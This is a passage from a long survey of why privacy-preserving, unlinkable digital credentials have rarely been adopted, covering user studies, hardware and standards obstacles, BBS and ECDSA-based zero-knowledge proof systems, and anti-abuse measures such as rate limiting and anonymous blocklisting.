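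### What people say they want

People do express concern about showing identity documents online. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company, and 70% were unwilling to provide their child's. Yet when the identity-checking company Jumio ran a survey that year, 68% of consumers worldwide and 62% of Americans were open to using a digital ID. Answers depend heavily on the question, and these results are compatible, since a person may dislike sending a photograph of a passport to Facebook but be happy to use an official app.

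Neither survey asked people to weigh privacy against anything else. *User Acceptance Factors* adapts a formula from the economist Alessandro Acquisti that does:

benefit = V × P + A × Q − C

Here V is the value of the task to the user, and P is the chance of completing it with a given technology. A is the value of staying anonymous, Q is the chance that the technology protects anonymity, and C is the effort of using the technology.

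In an example with invented numbers, a reader values an article at 10 and anonymity at 1. Google login works 98% of the time but protects anonymity only 10% of the time, so it scores 9.8 + 0.1 = 9.9 before counting effort. An unlinkable credential protects anonymity 90% of the time but works only 90% of the time, so it scores 9 + 0.9 = 9.9. The credential only ties with Google despite its much better privacy, so the reader will choose whichever takes less effort. The Patras researchers tried to fill in the formula from their questionnaires, but the results poorly matched students' direct answers about whether the benefits exceeded the effort.

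Crowder and colleagues provide better evidence on how people weigh privacy against usefulness. In 2019, they recruited 812 British people, representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read one of 24 versions of a website about an unlinkable credential system, then rated the system and said whether they intended to use it. Usefulness in everyday tasks predicted that intention much better than usefulness for privacy. With the other ratings held equal, a rating one standard deviation higher for everyday usefulness predicted an intention 0.60 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.22 for privacy usefulness and 0.17 for ease of use. General concern about privacy had only a small total effect, partly because its components had opposing effects.

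The participants judged a website rather than a working wallet, and their ratings and intentions came from the same questionnaire, so the coefficients don't prove that everyday usefulness causes adoption. But the results were similar for the Patras students, who did use working credentials. Their intention to use the system again correlated at 0.73 with its usefulness for course evaluation, and at 0.42 with its usefulness for privacy. Both studies suggest that privacy has some influence on adoption, but that few people will adopt a credential for privacy alone.

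### What people understand

Many students in the Patras trial did not understand what the technology kept private, even though they studied computer science and had heard an introductory lecture on it. Sixty students heard the lecture, 45 of them joined the trial, and 30 returned the questionnaire. Only half of those 30 knew that their smart card did not send their matriculation number to the evaluation system. A third knew that the card proved they had attended enough lectures without sending the exact number. Most thought that the system hid their network address, which it did not.

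Despite these mistakes, the students' average intention to use the system again was 4.3 out of 5, and 80% said they trusted it. Their understanding of the system had no significant correlation with any other answer. In the first round of the trial, Benenson, Girard and colleagues (2014) had found that students who understood the system better also rated it as more useful, but this link did not reappear in the second round. The sample was self-selected, since students who found the system inconvenient or untrustworthy could stay out of the trial.

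Better explanations might help a little. *Evoking Comprehensive Mental Models of Anonymous Credentials* describes tests of three ways to present the idea in an online shop, and notes that it has no obvious real-world analogy. A physical card shows everything printed on it, so a card that proves its owner's age without showing a birth date seems strange. Crowder and colleagues found that plain language made their system seem easier to use, but the total effect of plain language on intention to use the system was only 0.08.

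If people can use and trust a credential without understanding it, poor understanding is not much of a barrier to adoption, but it does weaken the market for privacy. A user who can't tell an unlinkable wallet from a linkable one has no reason to prefer the unlinkable one, so a company that pays for that design can't expect to win customers with it. *User Acceptance Factors* concludes that political, legal and ethical considerations should drive adoption of the technology, because user demand won't.

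Interviews about personhood credentials suggest that people can be more suspicious of a private system than of a familiar one because the private system is new. Ide and Sharma (2025), in a study also titled *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people, most of them in the United States and Europe, after showing them a short explanatory video. Some participants saw a benefit, including one who earned money from online surveys and thought bots were taking her places, and another who was tired of meeting bots in games. But a participant who had heard of World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, preferred email because "I know what they are keeping". Email is easier to trace, but she felt she understood the risk.

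The participants also disagreed about who should issue the credentials. In a survey after the interviews, they trusted governments most, followed by non-profit organisations. But one said she did not want a government credential for social media, because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Unlinkability is meant to remove that risk, so her objection suggests that it had not persuaded her. Others asked for repeated face scans, limits on where a credential would work, or a video call in which the applicant shows the whole room. These measures might stop people from sharing or selling credentials, but they would also collect more personal data. The sample was small and well educated, and 65% had a background in technology, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

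### What people do

Questionnaires probably overstate how carefully people protect their data. In *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in Germany, France and Italy which official documents they would disclose to various websites. In a separate simulation, 1,002 people in the EU accepted or declined requests one at a time. Almost nobody in the survey said they would give their medical records to LinkedIn, but about 31% of those who received the request in the simulation agreed. For sending a diploma to an online pharmacy, the figures were about 2% and 29%. About 20% in the simulation gave their official ID to news websites.

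Some participants misunderstood what a credential was for. About 34% gave an online shop proof that they held a bank account, apparently because they thought they could pay with it.

The two groups contained different people, and nobody in the simulation risked real data, so the true gap may be smaller. The researchers also left out selective disclosure and gave no reason for most of the requests. But real websites could make refusal harder, for example by withholding their services.

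People seem to care somewhat about privacy but have little idea which requests are reasonable. When the simulated wallet displayed expert recommendations, the average rate of mistakes fell from about 15% to 7%. If people didn't care, the advice should have made little difference, although some may have followed it just because it was on the screen.

Unlinkability can't protect a reader who gives a news site their official ID. A site that wants personal data may therefore be able to accept unlinkable credentials and ask users for more data. Websites will have to register the data they intend to request from European wallets, but Zingg and colleagues doubt that anyone can check what may be hundreds of thousands of registrations.

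### What happens when the phone is lost

A person who forgets a password can ask the site for a new one. Recovering an unlinkable credential is harder, because the issuer never sees the secret key that generates the holder's pseudonyms. If the key was only on a lost phone, the issuer can check the person's passport again and grant a new credential, but the new key will produce new pseudonyms, so every site will treat the person as a new user. A spammer could also pretend to have lost a phone to open a second account on each site. The issuer could prevent both problems by keeping a copy of each key, but it could then work out everyone's pseudonyms.

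The alternative is for users to back up their own keys, but this only helps those who do it in time. Ide and Sharma examined the recovery process and user reviews of two existing apps. BrightID, which uses a person's social connections to judge whether they are unique, lets trusted contacts restore an account. One reviewer complained that anyone who had not chosen these contacts in advance had to open a new account, which "defeats the purpose of the app". World's app asks users to connect their Google Drive for a backup, and may leave them stuck if they don't finish. Using Google Drive also means that a credential designed to reduce reliance on large platforms may depend on one for recovery.

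The Patras students could back up their smart cards at home, and their anxiety about losing a card averaged only 2.2 out of 5, though they stood to lose only a course evaluation. Remembering how to use the system bothered them more, scoring 3.3, the highest of the eight usability burdens they rated. This may be a problem for any credential that people rarely use, and the shortage of places that accept credentials makes it worse.

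For a website, each of these difficulties means a support request or a lost customer. Logging in through a platform such as Google avoids most of them, since Google already helps people get back into their accounts.

### Where the explanation falls short

Several companies have adopted unlinkable schemes without being legally required to. Signal sells nothing to advertisers and attracts users by collecting little data, so private groups serve its interests. Chip makers could likewise offer DAA to their customers as a privacy feature. These cases fit the incentive explanation, but it's easy to find a motive after a company has adopted a scheme. The explanation is useful only if it predicts which companies are likely to adopt one, based on who would pay and who would benefit.

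Yivi fits this view less well, because the Dutch organisations that accept its credentials face much the same costs as organisations elsewhere. Public bodies may feel more obliged to protect privacy than advertising-funded sites do, but that would apply outside the Netherlands too. People are also sometimes willing to enrol in something new. *Clear Human Web* (2026) reports that World counts about 18 million verified people, though that figure measures enrolment, not how often people use the credential.

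The European wallet is the most serious problem for the argument about advertising. It doesn't depend on advertising revenue, and Moro finds that unlinkable designs would not significantly affect its funding. Yet *Clear Human Web* notes that the wallet's default formats are linkable by both the issuer and sites. So even if every advertising-funded company had supported unlinkable credentials, something else would still have favoured linkable ones.

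A broader version of the incentive explanation can still account for this. Governments also have budgets and deadlines, and Moro argues that public institutions prefer small changes to existing systems. An official will probably be blamed if they choose new cryptography and the launch is late, but is unlikely to be blamed for the privacy flaws of a familiar format. In this version, though, the main explanation is the difficulty of changing existing systems, which itself still needs to be explained.

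### How to test it

If incentives are the main obstacle, sites that have ignored unlinkable credentials for years should start to accept them when a government pays for integration, or when bots cost them more than they earn from identified users. People should also adopt credentials that make a familiar task quicker, and mostly ignore those that offer only privacy.

The explanation would be weaker if sites still refused credentials when the software was free, many of their customers had credentials and the saving was clear. They would then probably be refusing because of certification, incompatible equipment or fear of fraud. The explanation would also be weaker if many people chose a slower unlinkable login over an easy platform login shown beside it. A website could test this by showing both options to some of its visitors in random order and counting how many people complete each one.

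## The view that existing hardware, standards and certification keep it out

On this view, unlinkable credentials have rarely been deployed because it is hard to make them run on the phones people own, work with the equipment issuers already use to sign documents, and satisfy auditors who accept only approved algorithms. Slamanig considers the cryptography mature and blames slow standards and incompatible hardware, though he sets out to cover only technical barriers. Anja Lehmann, a cryptographer at the Hasso Plattner Institute, and Christian Bormann of Germany's innovation agency SPRIND make a similar case about the European identity wallet. In *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) compare the wallet's requirements to an order to fly to the moon by car, because European law calls for unlinkability but the wallet's technical rules assume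 ordinary signatures.

### Why BBS needs a different curve

Most of this equipment uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, with a standard curve called P-256. A curve is a set of points that a computer can add together. Adding x copies of a point Q together gives a point X = xQ. A computer can calculate X quickly even when x has more than 70 digits, but no ordinary computer can feasibly find x from Q and X. The issuer can therefore keep x as its secret key and publish X.

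The leading candidate for unlinkable credentials is BBS, a signature scheme from 2004 named after its inventors, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. A group of cryptographers recommended it for the European wallet. It works as follows:

1. The issuer turns the facts in the credential into numbers m₁ to mₙ and combines them into one point, B = P + m₁H₁ + … + mₙHₙ. P and the H's are fixed public points.
2. The issuer picks a random number s and computes A = B/(x + s). The signature is A together with s.
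3. The verifier has to confirm that multiplying A by x + s gives B, but it doesn't know x.

The third step is impossible on a curve like P-256, because the verifier would have to multiply A by a number that it has only in the hidden form X. A pairing solves this. It is a function that takes two points and satisfies pair(aU, bV) = pair(U, V)ᵃᵇ, so it can multiply two hidden numbers. The verifier checks that

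pair(A, X + sQ) = pair(B, Q)

If the signature is valid, the left side is pair(B/(x + s), (x + s)Q), and the two factors cancel.

In a private presentation, the holder's wallet multiplies A by a fresh random number and sends the result, so each verifier sees a different point. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the point came from a valid signature on the facts disclosed. Bormann and Lehmann estimate that this takes about 10 milliseconds and produces a proof of about 1 kB.

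Computers can evaluate pairings in reasonable time only on special "pairing-friendly" curves, such as BLS12-381. According to Slamanig, the chips that protect secret keys typically offer RSA or ECDSA, and for ECDSA only a few standard curves such as P-256. Software is less of a problem. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes a prototype that uses an existing BBS library, but notes that everyone involved has to support the right curves.

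### A standard that phone makers never built

A wallet app could run BBS entirely in software, but the credential would then be a file that anyone could copy. If a holder sold a thousand copies, unlinkability would make them hard to spot. Device binding prevents copies from working on other phones. The issuer puts the public key of the phone's secure element into the credential, and at each presentation the chip signs a random challenge from the verifier. A copy on another phone fails because that phone can't produce the signature.

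An ordinary device signature would also identify the phone, so an unlinkable credential needs a way to prove that the right chip took part without revealing the chip's key. According to Lehmann, in *Innovation Highlights of EUDI Funke*, researchers had worked out how to do this by 2010, and a standard for the chip's interface followed in 2013. Phone makers never implemented the standard, and nobody can add it to the secure elements already in people's phones.

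The chip would have needed to do little. In the version Lehmann describes, it picks a random number, computes one point from it, hashes that point with the message, and returns one sum involving its secret key, without having to compute a pairing. Chips in ordinary computers gained a similar function for Direct Anonymous Attestation, so mass production was feasible. Yubico, which makes security keys, has since built device binding for zero-knowledge credentials into its hardware, and complained mainly that it took two calls to the chip rather than one.

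Phone makers may have seen no demand for the function in 2013, so the hardware barrier may partly result from weak incentives. But the barrier remains even when demand appears, because a government that wants unlinkable credentials today still has to work with the phones its citizens own.

### Approved algorithms and unfinished standards

An official identity card on a phone needs approved cryptography as well as the right chip. In Europe, all the cryptography in such regulated uses must appear in a catalogue of agreed mechanisms, now kept by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Lehmann (2025), in *EU Digital Identity & Anonymous Credentials*, lists the approved signatures as ECDSA, RSA and Schnorr, all classical schemes. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, by ISRG, the non-profit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, points out that the American, British and German authorities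 have not approved the algorithms best suited to zero-knowledge proofs.

An algorithm also needs a published standard so that one company's wallet can work with another company's verifier, and BBS needs several. The Internet Engineering Task Force's research arm has drafts for the signature, blind issuance and pseudonyms, but its draft on pairing-friendly curves expired in 2022. In 2025, Lehmann reported that the main reference for one such curve, BLS12-381, was a company's blog post. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a standard that includes BBS since 2013, but that version signs only one attribute, too few for a driving licence. Lehmann says in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (2026) that ISO has only just started work on a standard for credentials with several attributes, and that the European standards body ETSI is working on one for the wallet.

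Slamanig says that large bodies such as ISO can take several years to finish a standard. Existing standards can also hinder unlinkable credentials. The ISO format for mobile driving licences, mdoc, was not designed for them and has its own selective disclosure based on salted hashes, so an issuer that wanted to use BBS with it might have to invent an intermediate format.

Lehmann also asks whether every new feature will need its own standard. A useful credential has to prove that it hasn't expired, and may also have to produce a pseudonym or show that its holder is old enough. She proposes standardising a core proof and separate modules that attach to it, so that engineers can add a feature without redesigning and recertifying the whole proof.

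### Moro's three routes

Moro fits these obstacles into a broader theory. Once organisations adopt a technology, they write software for it, train staff in it and put it into their contracts and rules, all of which make the next change harder. He divides the resulting constraints into four kinds. Technological constraints include phones' limited memory and the short-range connections that carry credentials. Economic constraints are the costs described in the previous section. Organisational constraints come from routines, such as how staff replace keys or help people who have lost a credential. Institutional constraints come from auditors who expect familiar evidence and from conflicting laws, such as data protection rules that limit the information a bank keeps and money-laundering rules that require it to identify customers and keep records.

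He then compares three routes for the European wallet: keeping ordinary signatures and salted hashes, replacing them with a scheme such as BBS, or keeping the ordinary signature and adding a zero-knowledge proof. He scores each route on eight criteria, four of which appear here; higher scores are better.

| Criterion | Ordinary signatures | BBS and similar | Proof on top of ordinary signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
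| Privacy | Low to medium | High | High |
| Fit with phones and networks | High | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Compatibility with existing systems | High | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Fit with regulation and certification | Medium to high | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Moro thinks the wallet defaults to the ordinary route because that route is worse than the others only on privacy. BBS is at a disadvantage because issuers, wallet makers and verifiers would all have to change at once. He recommends the third route, starting with uses such as age checks, because a wallet can still use the ordinary credential when a verifier doesn't accept the proof.

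The scores are Moro's judgements rather than measurements, and he based them on technical documents and published benchmarks. They also depend on how he frames the question. In the paper, he rates proofs on top of ordinary signatures above BBS on long-term cost, but in his talk at the same workshop he rates them below BBS on a similar criterion, "deployment sustainability". The criteria differ somewhat, but a ranking that can reverse with the wording is a weak basis for choosing between the two approaches.

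### Proving that an ordinary signature exists

The third route is the main answer to the hardware problem. The issuer signs with ECDSA as before, and the phone's chip also signs with ECDSA. The wallet then proves that it holds two valid signatures without showing either. Google's version is called Longfellow, and a presentation goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a question, such as whether the holder is over 18, and a random challenge. The secure element signs the challenge.
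2. The wallet runs the checks that a verifier would normally run. It hashes the document, checks the issuer's signature, finds the chip's public key in the document, uses it to check the chip's signature, and looks up the answer. Google's engineers have written these checks as a circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that gives the right final result only if every check passes.
3. The wallet commits to its secret inputs and to a set of random masks. To do so, it expands the numbers with an error-correcting code, hashes the result and sends the hash. It can't change the numbers afterwards.
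4. A technique called sumcheck replaces the job of checking the whole circuit with a series of short random tests, working back from the result to the inputs. The wallet hides each of its answers behind a mask.
5. A second technique, Ligero, shows that the hidden answers would have passed and that they match the committed inputs. The wallet opens a few randomly chosen pieces of the encoded data, too few to reveal anything about the inputs.

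The verifier learns the answer to its question, and never sees the document, the signatures or the chip's key.

Step 5 can rely on a few pieces because of the error-correcting code, which is called Reed–Solomon. In the simplest case, the wallet treats two numbers as the start and slope of a straight line and records the line's height at 100 places. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the wallet switched to other numbers, at least 99 of the 100 heights would be wrong. A verifier that checked one random place would catch the switch at least 99% of the time, and checking several places makes it extremely unlikely that cheating goes undetected. The real code uses curves with many more coefficients, and adds random coefficients so that the opened pieces reveal nothing about the wallet's numbers.

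This encoding also made ECDSA difficult. The usual fast method only works in number systems with a particular structure, which the arithmetic of P-256 lacks. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2024) found an efficient way to encode in the number systems ECDSA needs and designed circuits specifically for it. Proving one signature took 60 milliseconds, and a full presentation of an mdoc document took 1.2 seconds on a phone.

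They also gave up very short proofs, which many proof systems aim for. In their talk *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2025) explained that the verifier is usually a large website with plenty of computing power, so the design should reduce the phone's work instead. A Longfellow proof is about 300 kB, which is no larger than a photograph on a web page but about a hundred times what the largest QR code can hold.

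### Longfellow, Crescent, OpenAC and Vega

At least three other systems take the same approach. One is Crescent, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, which does most of its computation once, when the holder receives the credential, and reuses the result. eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025), a technical comparison, reports that on a workstation processor this first stage took 140 seconds and 1.1 GB for a mobile driving licence, and 20 seconds for a simpler credential format. These figures don't include device binding. Groth16, the proof system Crescent uses for the first stage, also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and must then destroy the secrets, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat ruled out a trusted setup for Longfellow because they thought it would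 be difficult or impossible to organise.

Microsoft's newer system, Vega, needs no trusted setup. According to Microsoft's *Vega*, it proves the holder's age from a mobile driving licence in 92 milliseconds, and the verifier checks the proof in 23. It saves time in three ways:

- The standard hash function processes a document 64 bytes at a time, so a licence of about 2 kB takes some 30 identical steps. Vega merges the 30 steps into one before proving it.
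- The wallet prepares the parts of the proof that never change once. For each presentation, it mixes in new randomness so that nobody can link two proofs.
- The circuit doesn't read through the whole document. The wallet states, for example, that the chip's public key starts at byte 847, and the circuit checks that the right label is there. eid-privacy found that reading the document was the largest cost in both Crescent and Longfellow.

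OpenAC, published in 2026, is also designed to work without a trusted setup. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Time to make a proof | Device | Proof size | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow | 1.2 seconds | Phone (Google Pixel 6) | About 300 kB | No |
| Crescent | 140 seconds once per licence; later proofs – | Workstation | – | Yes |
| OpenAC | – | – | – | No |
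| Vega | 92 milliseconds | "Commodity client device" | 108 kB | No |

The times for Vega and Longfellow are not directly comparable. Microsoft doesn't say that its "commodity client device" was a phone, and Longfellow ran faster on a computer than on a phone. D'Intino reported 750 milliseconds on an ordinary PC processor in a February 2025 message to a web standards mailing list. Longfellow's verification time of 0.68 seconds, listed in eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, was also measured on a phone, whereas a website would use a server. Still, if Vega is even roughly as fast on phones, Moro's low score for this route's fit with phones is already out of date.

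Longfellow is the closest of the four to everyday use. Google has released the code, and ISRG has written its own version, which the SIROS Foundation plans to build into a European wallet called wwWallet. These steps are preparation, and don't yet show how many people can make such a proof. Crescent and OpenAC are research designs, and Microsoft presented Vega as research code that it would soon release.

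### Changing the issuer but not the phone

A compromise between BBS and these systems would keep ECDSA in the phone but not for the issuer. Lehmann considers ECDSA avoidable for the issuer, which signs on something like a secure server that it can replace. She considers it unavoidable for now in the phone, because the secure element there is much harder to change.

The company Ubique built a wallet on this principle for an innovation competition. The issuer uses BBS to sign a set of facts that includes the phone's ordinary P-256 key. The phone signs the challenge with ECDSA, and the wallet proves that the signature matches that key without revealing it. Lehmann calls it the first deployment of a zero-knowledge wallet with device binding on existing phone chips, and reports that it takes 800 milliseconds and 150 kB. Bormann and Lehmann set out the choices below, with figures they describe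 as rough guesses.

| Issuer signs with | Phone signs with | Time | Proof size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A signature on a BBS-friendly curve | 10 ms | 1 kB | Phones lack the chip function |
| BBS | ECDSA, simple proofs | 400 ms | 175 kB | Issuer has to change |
| BBS | ECDSA, small circuit | 400 ms | 1.5 kB | Issuer has to change |
| ECDSA | ECDSA, large circuit | 400 ms | 300 kB | Complex to check and certify |

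An issuer can keep its current signatures and rely on a large circuit that few people can audit, or it can wait for BBS signatures to be approved and use a simpler proof. In *SoK*, a survey of both approaches, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) treat standards as the main thing still missing.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could derive an issuer's secret key from its elliptic-curve public key. Whoever had one could forge both BBS credentials and the ECDSA credentials that governments issue now. Longfellow's proof system relies on hash functions, which researchers expect to withstand quantum attack, but this doesn't protect the ECDSA signature itself. A forger could sign a false credential with the derived key and then use Longfellow to prove that the signature is valid.

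Moro argues that the threat from quantum computers favours proofs built on top of ordinary signatures, since an issuer could switch to a quantum-resistant signature and engineers would only have to adapt the circuit. This works for Longfellow but less well for Crescent, because Groth16, its proof system, depends on pairings and would also have to be replaced.

Quantum computers threaten the future security of BBS credentials more than the privacy of past uses. That privacy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. As with Chaum's blind signatures, the record of a presentation fits every holder who could have disclosed the same facts, so even a quantum computer couldn't tell which of them made it. Nor would a key broken in 2040 let anyone into a website in 2026. Lehmann therefore considers the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography less urgent for credentials than for encryption,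 where an attacker can store messages today and read them later. She adds that for a low-risk use such as an age check, a quantum attack might cost more than it was worth. That reasoning is less reassuring for personhood credentials, because a forger who broke one issuer's key could make credentials for any number of fake people.

The main candidates to replace BBS use lattices, grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. IBM and an EU project have built prototypes, but Slamanig thinks researchers haven't yet studied the schemes enough. Many of these schemes use structured lattices, whose regular pattern speeds up computation. The main American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, also use them.

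Confidence in those standards doesn't automatically carry over to lattice credentials, because they use different parameters and sometimes newer assumptions. Cryptographers have to check each design separately, and would have to do so again after any advance in attacks on structured lattices. A successful attack could also do more damage than one on BBS, because privacy in many lattice designs depends on a lattice problem being hard to solve. A verifier that kept its records might later be able to link them.

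### If hardware was the obstacle, adoption should follow

Longfellow and Vega work with the signatures issuers already use and the phones people already have. If incompatible hardware was the only obstacle, unlinkable credentials should now spread quickly.

Supporters of the hardware explanation can fairly ask for more time, because certification and standards are still obstacles. Cybernetica's *ZKP in Production Wallets and Tenders* (2026) summarises a May 2026 talk by the engineer Aivo Kalu on what several countries were buying for their wallets. He said that key standards were still unfinished, and asked whether real zero-knowledge proofs were reaching production at all. Slow adoption over the next year or two would therefore be weak evidence against the hardware explanation.

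The older failures are harder to explain this way. CardSpace ran on ordinary computers, and U-Prove and Idemix worked in software. The websites that ignored them accepted passwords, which anyone can copy, so the lack of a secure element can't have been their reason. Lehmann herself says age proofs don't always need the highest level of security. Hardware and certification explain well why a government couldn't put BBS into a national identity card in 2026, but not why a discussion forum or a newspaper, which needed nobody's approval, didn't use something simpler in 2011.

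## The view that unlinkability makes abuse too hard to stop

One view is that privacy-preserving credentials have rarely spread because unlinkability protects thieves, spammers and money launderers as well as it protects honest users. Websites catch a good deal of fraud by linking visits. If an account logs in from Lisbon at noon and from Manila at one o'clock, the site can guess that somebody has stolen the password and lock the account. With an unlinkable credential, the site can't tell whether those visits came from one person or two. This may have been a better reason for a forum to ignore U-Prove in 2011 than money or hardware.

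Many of the people who would have to approve privacy-preserving credentials seem to think that unlinkability makes abuse too hard to stop. Moro writes that institutions equate security with being able to trace a transaction afterwards and decide who is liable.

### One theft, many false users

Suppose a thief copies an "over 18" credential and its secret key from a laptop and shares the file online. If the credential were linkable, the same signature would appear in thousands of logs, and the issuer could cancel it. An unlinkable credential produces a fresh proof each time, so a site can't tell whether a thousand proofs come from a thousand adults with their own credentials or a thousand people sharing the stolen one. The owner may never notice the theft, since the original still works.

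*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the problem with a computer game. If players prove only that they hold a licence, a million people could play on the same one.

Device binding makes copying much harder, because the key stays inside a chip. But sites have to accept proofs from every phone model that issuers allow, and they can't see which model produced a given proof. An attacker who can extract keys from one cheap model can therefore supply false users to every site. Babel and Sedlmeir (2023) note in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* that attackers can sometimes use clues such as timing to infer secrets held in trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a phone's main processor that are more flexible than secure elements.

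An issuer could refuse phones with weak security, but that would shut out people who can't afford better ones. It could also write the phone's model into the credential, so that a site could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the model is not on a list of broken ones. This would limit the damage once someone discovered a break, but every honest owner of that model would also lose access.

Copying does less harm with personhood credentials than with age credentials. All copies of a credential contain the same secret key, so they all produce the same pseudonym at a given forum, and a thief with a thousand copies gets only one account there. An age proof usually comes without a pseudonym, so one leaked copy could let every teenager in a country pass an age check.

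### A hundred presentations a day

Designers can cap the use of an age credential without making it linkable. The wallet attaches a serial number to each presentation, computed with the same kind of function that generates pseudonyms:

serial number = PRF(K, date, i)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, K is the secret key in the credential, and i is a counter that starts at 0 each day. The wallet also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed K, that the date is today's, and that i is a whole number from 0 to N − 1. The site rejects any serial number that has already been used.

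If N = 100, K can produce only 100 different serial numbers a day, one for each value of i. However many copies a thief makes, every copy contains K and draws on the same 100 numbers. Once the copies and the original have used them all, the next presentation must repeat one, and the site rejects it. The next day, K produces 100 new numbers, which nobody without K can match to the old ones.

This works only if verifiers share the list. If 1,000 sites each kept their own, the copies could make 100 presentations at each, or 100,000 a day. A shared list needs an operator that answers quickly and rarely fails, because a site that can't reach it must turn customers away or risk accepting repeats. Storage is a smaller problem. If ten million people used all 100 presentations, at 32 bytes each, the list would take 32 GB, and the operator could delete it at the end of the day.

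N has to be high enough for the heaviest honest user, so most stolen credentials come with plenty of unused presentations. A thief with 10,000 stolen credentials could still make up to a million presentations a day.

Camenisch and colleagues made limits of this kind efficient. Their scheme counts uses across all verifiers together. The only earlier scheme, by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen, allowed one use per period. To keep a cheater's chance of success to one in a million, it required 1,417 exponentiations, the operation that accounts for most of the computation, for each use. The newer scheme required 13 for a limit of one use per period and 35 for a higher limit, though each of its exponentiations combines several simpler ones.

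Their scheme can also expose anyone who exceeds the limit. The idea is easiest to see with a straight line:

1. The holder's identity is the number 12, which is the height at which the line starts. The line's slope, 5, depends on K, the date and i, so it is the same whenever the holder reuses a slot.
2. A verifier sends a random challenge, 3. The wallet replies with the line's height at that point, 12 + 5 × 3 = 27, and proves that it calculated this correctly. Many lines pass through a single point, so the reply fits any identity.
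3. The holder reuses the slot elsewhere. The second verifier's challenge is 7, and the reply is 12 + 5 × 7 = 47.
4. The two verifiers compare notes. The height rose by 20 over 4 steps, so the slope is 5, and the line starts at 27 − 15 = 12.

Honest users stay anonymous even if the issuer and every verifier collude, and no official has to decide whom to expose. But the number 12 identifies the credential's owner, and a thief may have been the one using it. An honest device can also repeat a slot by accident, for example after a reset. Camenisch and colleagues therefore offer a version that tolerates a fixed number of repeats before it reveals anything.

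### Banning someone nobody can name

A site that gives each visitor a service-specific pseudonym can ban people easily. It puts the pseudonym on a list, and the holder has no way to make another. The difficulty arises when a site wants even one person's posts to be unlinkable, or when several sites want to enforce each other's bans. Cryptographers have a method for this too:

1. The site sends each visitor a fresh random string r. The wallet returns tag = PRF(K, r), with a proof that it used the key in a valid credential.
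2. If the visitor posts abuse, the site adds the pair (r, tag) to a public blocklist.
3. Every later visitor proves, for each of the M pairs on the list, that their own key would have produced a different tag.

The banned person can't complete the proof for their own entry. The site turns them away without learning who they are or which entry is theirs.

The proof takes longer and gets larger as M grows. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each entry adds one millisecond and 150 bytes to the proof.

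| Banned entries (M) | Time to prove | Data to send |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 15 kB |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 1.5 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 150 MB |

The site has to check all of this for every visitor, so a busy site has more work both because its list is longer and because it has more people to check. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) aims to remove this burden by dividing the blocklist into chunks. A wallet proves once that it is not in a chunk, then reuses that proof in a disguised form that sites can't recognise. The site's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a small fixed amount.

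The user's wallet still has to process new bans. In *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging*, Soler, Dafonte and colleagues (2025) timed this on one system. SNARKBlock took 17.87 seconds for each chunk of 1,024 entries. ALPACA, a newer scheme whose proofs stay the same size however long the list grows, took 0.39 seconds for each new ban. If a site banned 5,000 people a day, a daily visitor would spend about a minute and a half catching up with SNARKBlock, or 33 minutes with ALPACA. Someone returning after a month would need about 44 minutes with SNARKBlock and more than 16 hours with ALPACA. Few people would wait that long to post a comment, though a wallet could do some of the processing overnight.

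Soler and colleagues remove the need to catch up by listing the gaps between banned pseudonyms. If a group has banned pseudonyms 20, 50 and 70, a person whose pseudonym there would be 34 proves that it lies between 20 and 50, without revealing it. The wallet needs only the latest version of the list, and the amount of work depends on the maximum length the designers allow, not on the number of bans so far. A group can also enforce the bans of other groups it trusts, which requires one more proof per group. With 100 trusted groups, logging in takes about 15 seconds. The drawback is that each person keeps one pseudonym within a group, so members can link everything that person does there.

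Moderators need a way to undo mistaken bans, but lifting a ban can be harder than imposing one. *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing one SNARKBlock entry makes the remaining users redo their proofs, while ALPACA never deletes an entry and only records that it no longer counts. The paper proposes a scheme that can delete entries and update old proofs efficiently. Because that scheme competes with the other two, the paper's ranking of them needs independent tests.

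Moderators also often find abuse long after it happens. Some designs keep proofs short by requiring the site to judge every session promptly and in order. *Scored Anonymous Credentials* points out that one unjudged session can then hold up every user, and proposes a design in which a backlog affects only the users whose sessions are waiting. In *zk-promises*, Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues have users leave a "callback" with each post, which a moderator can later use to ban the poster or lower their reputation score without knowing who they are.

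These designs show that anonymity and moderation are compatible in principle, but they are much further from everyday use than the credentials themselves. The code released with zk-promises, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), carries a warning that it is "full of security vulnerabilities" and is for performance testing only.

### Cancelling a lost credential

A site bans people for what they do there, but an issuer may need to revoke a credential, canceling it everywhere, because its holder has lost a phone or obtained the credential by fraud. The simplest methods of revocation undo unlinkability.

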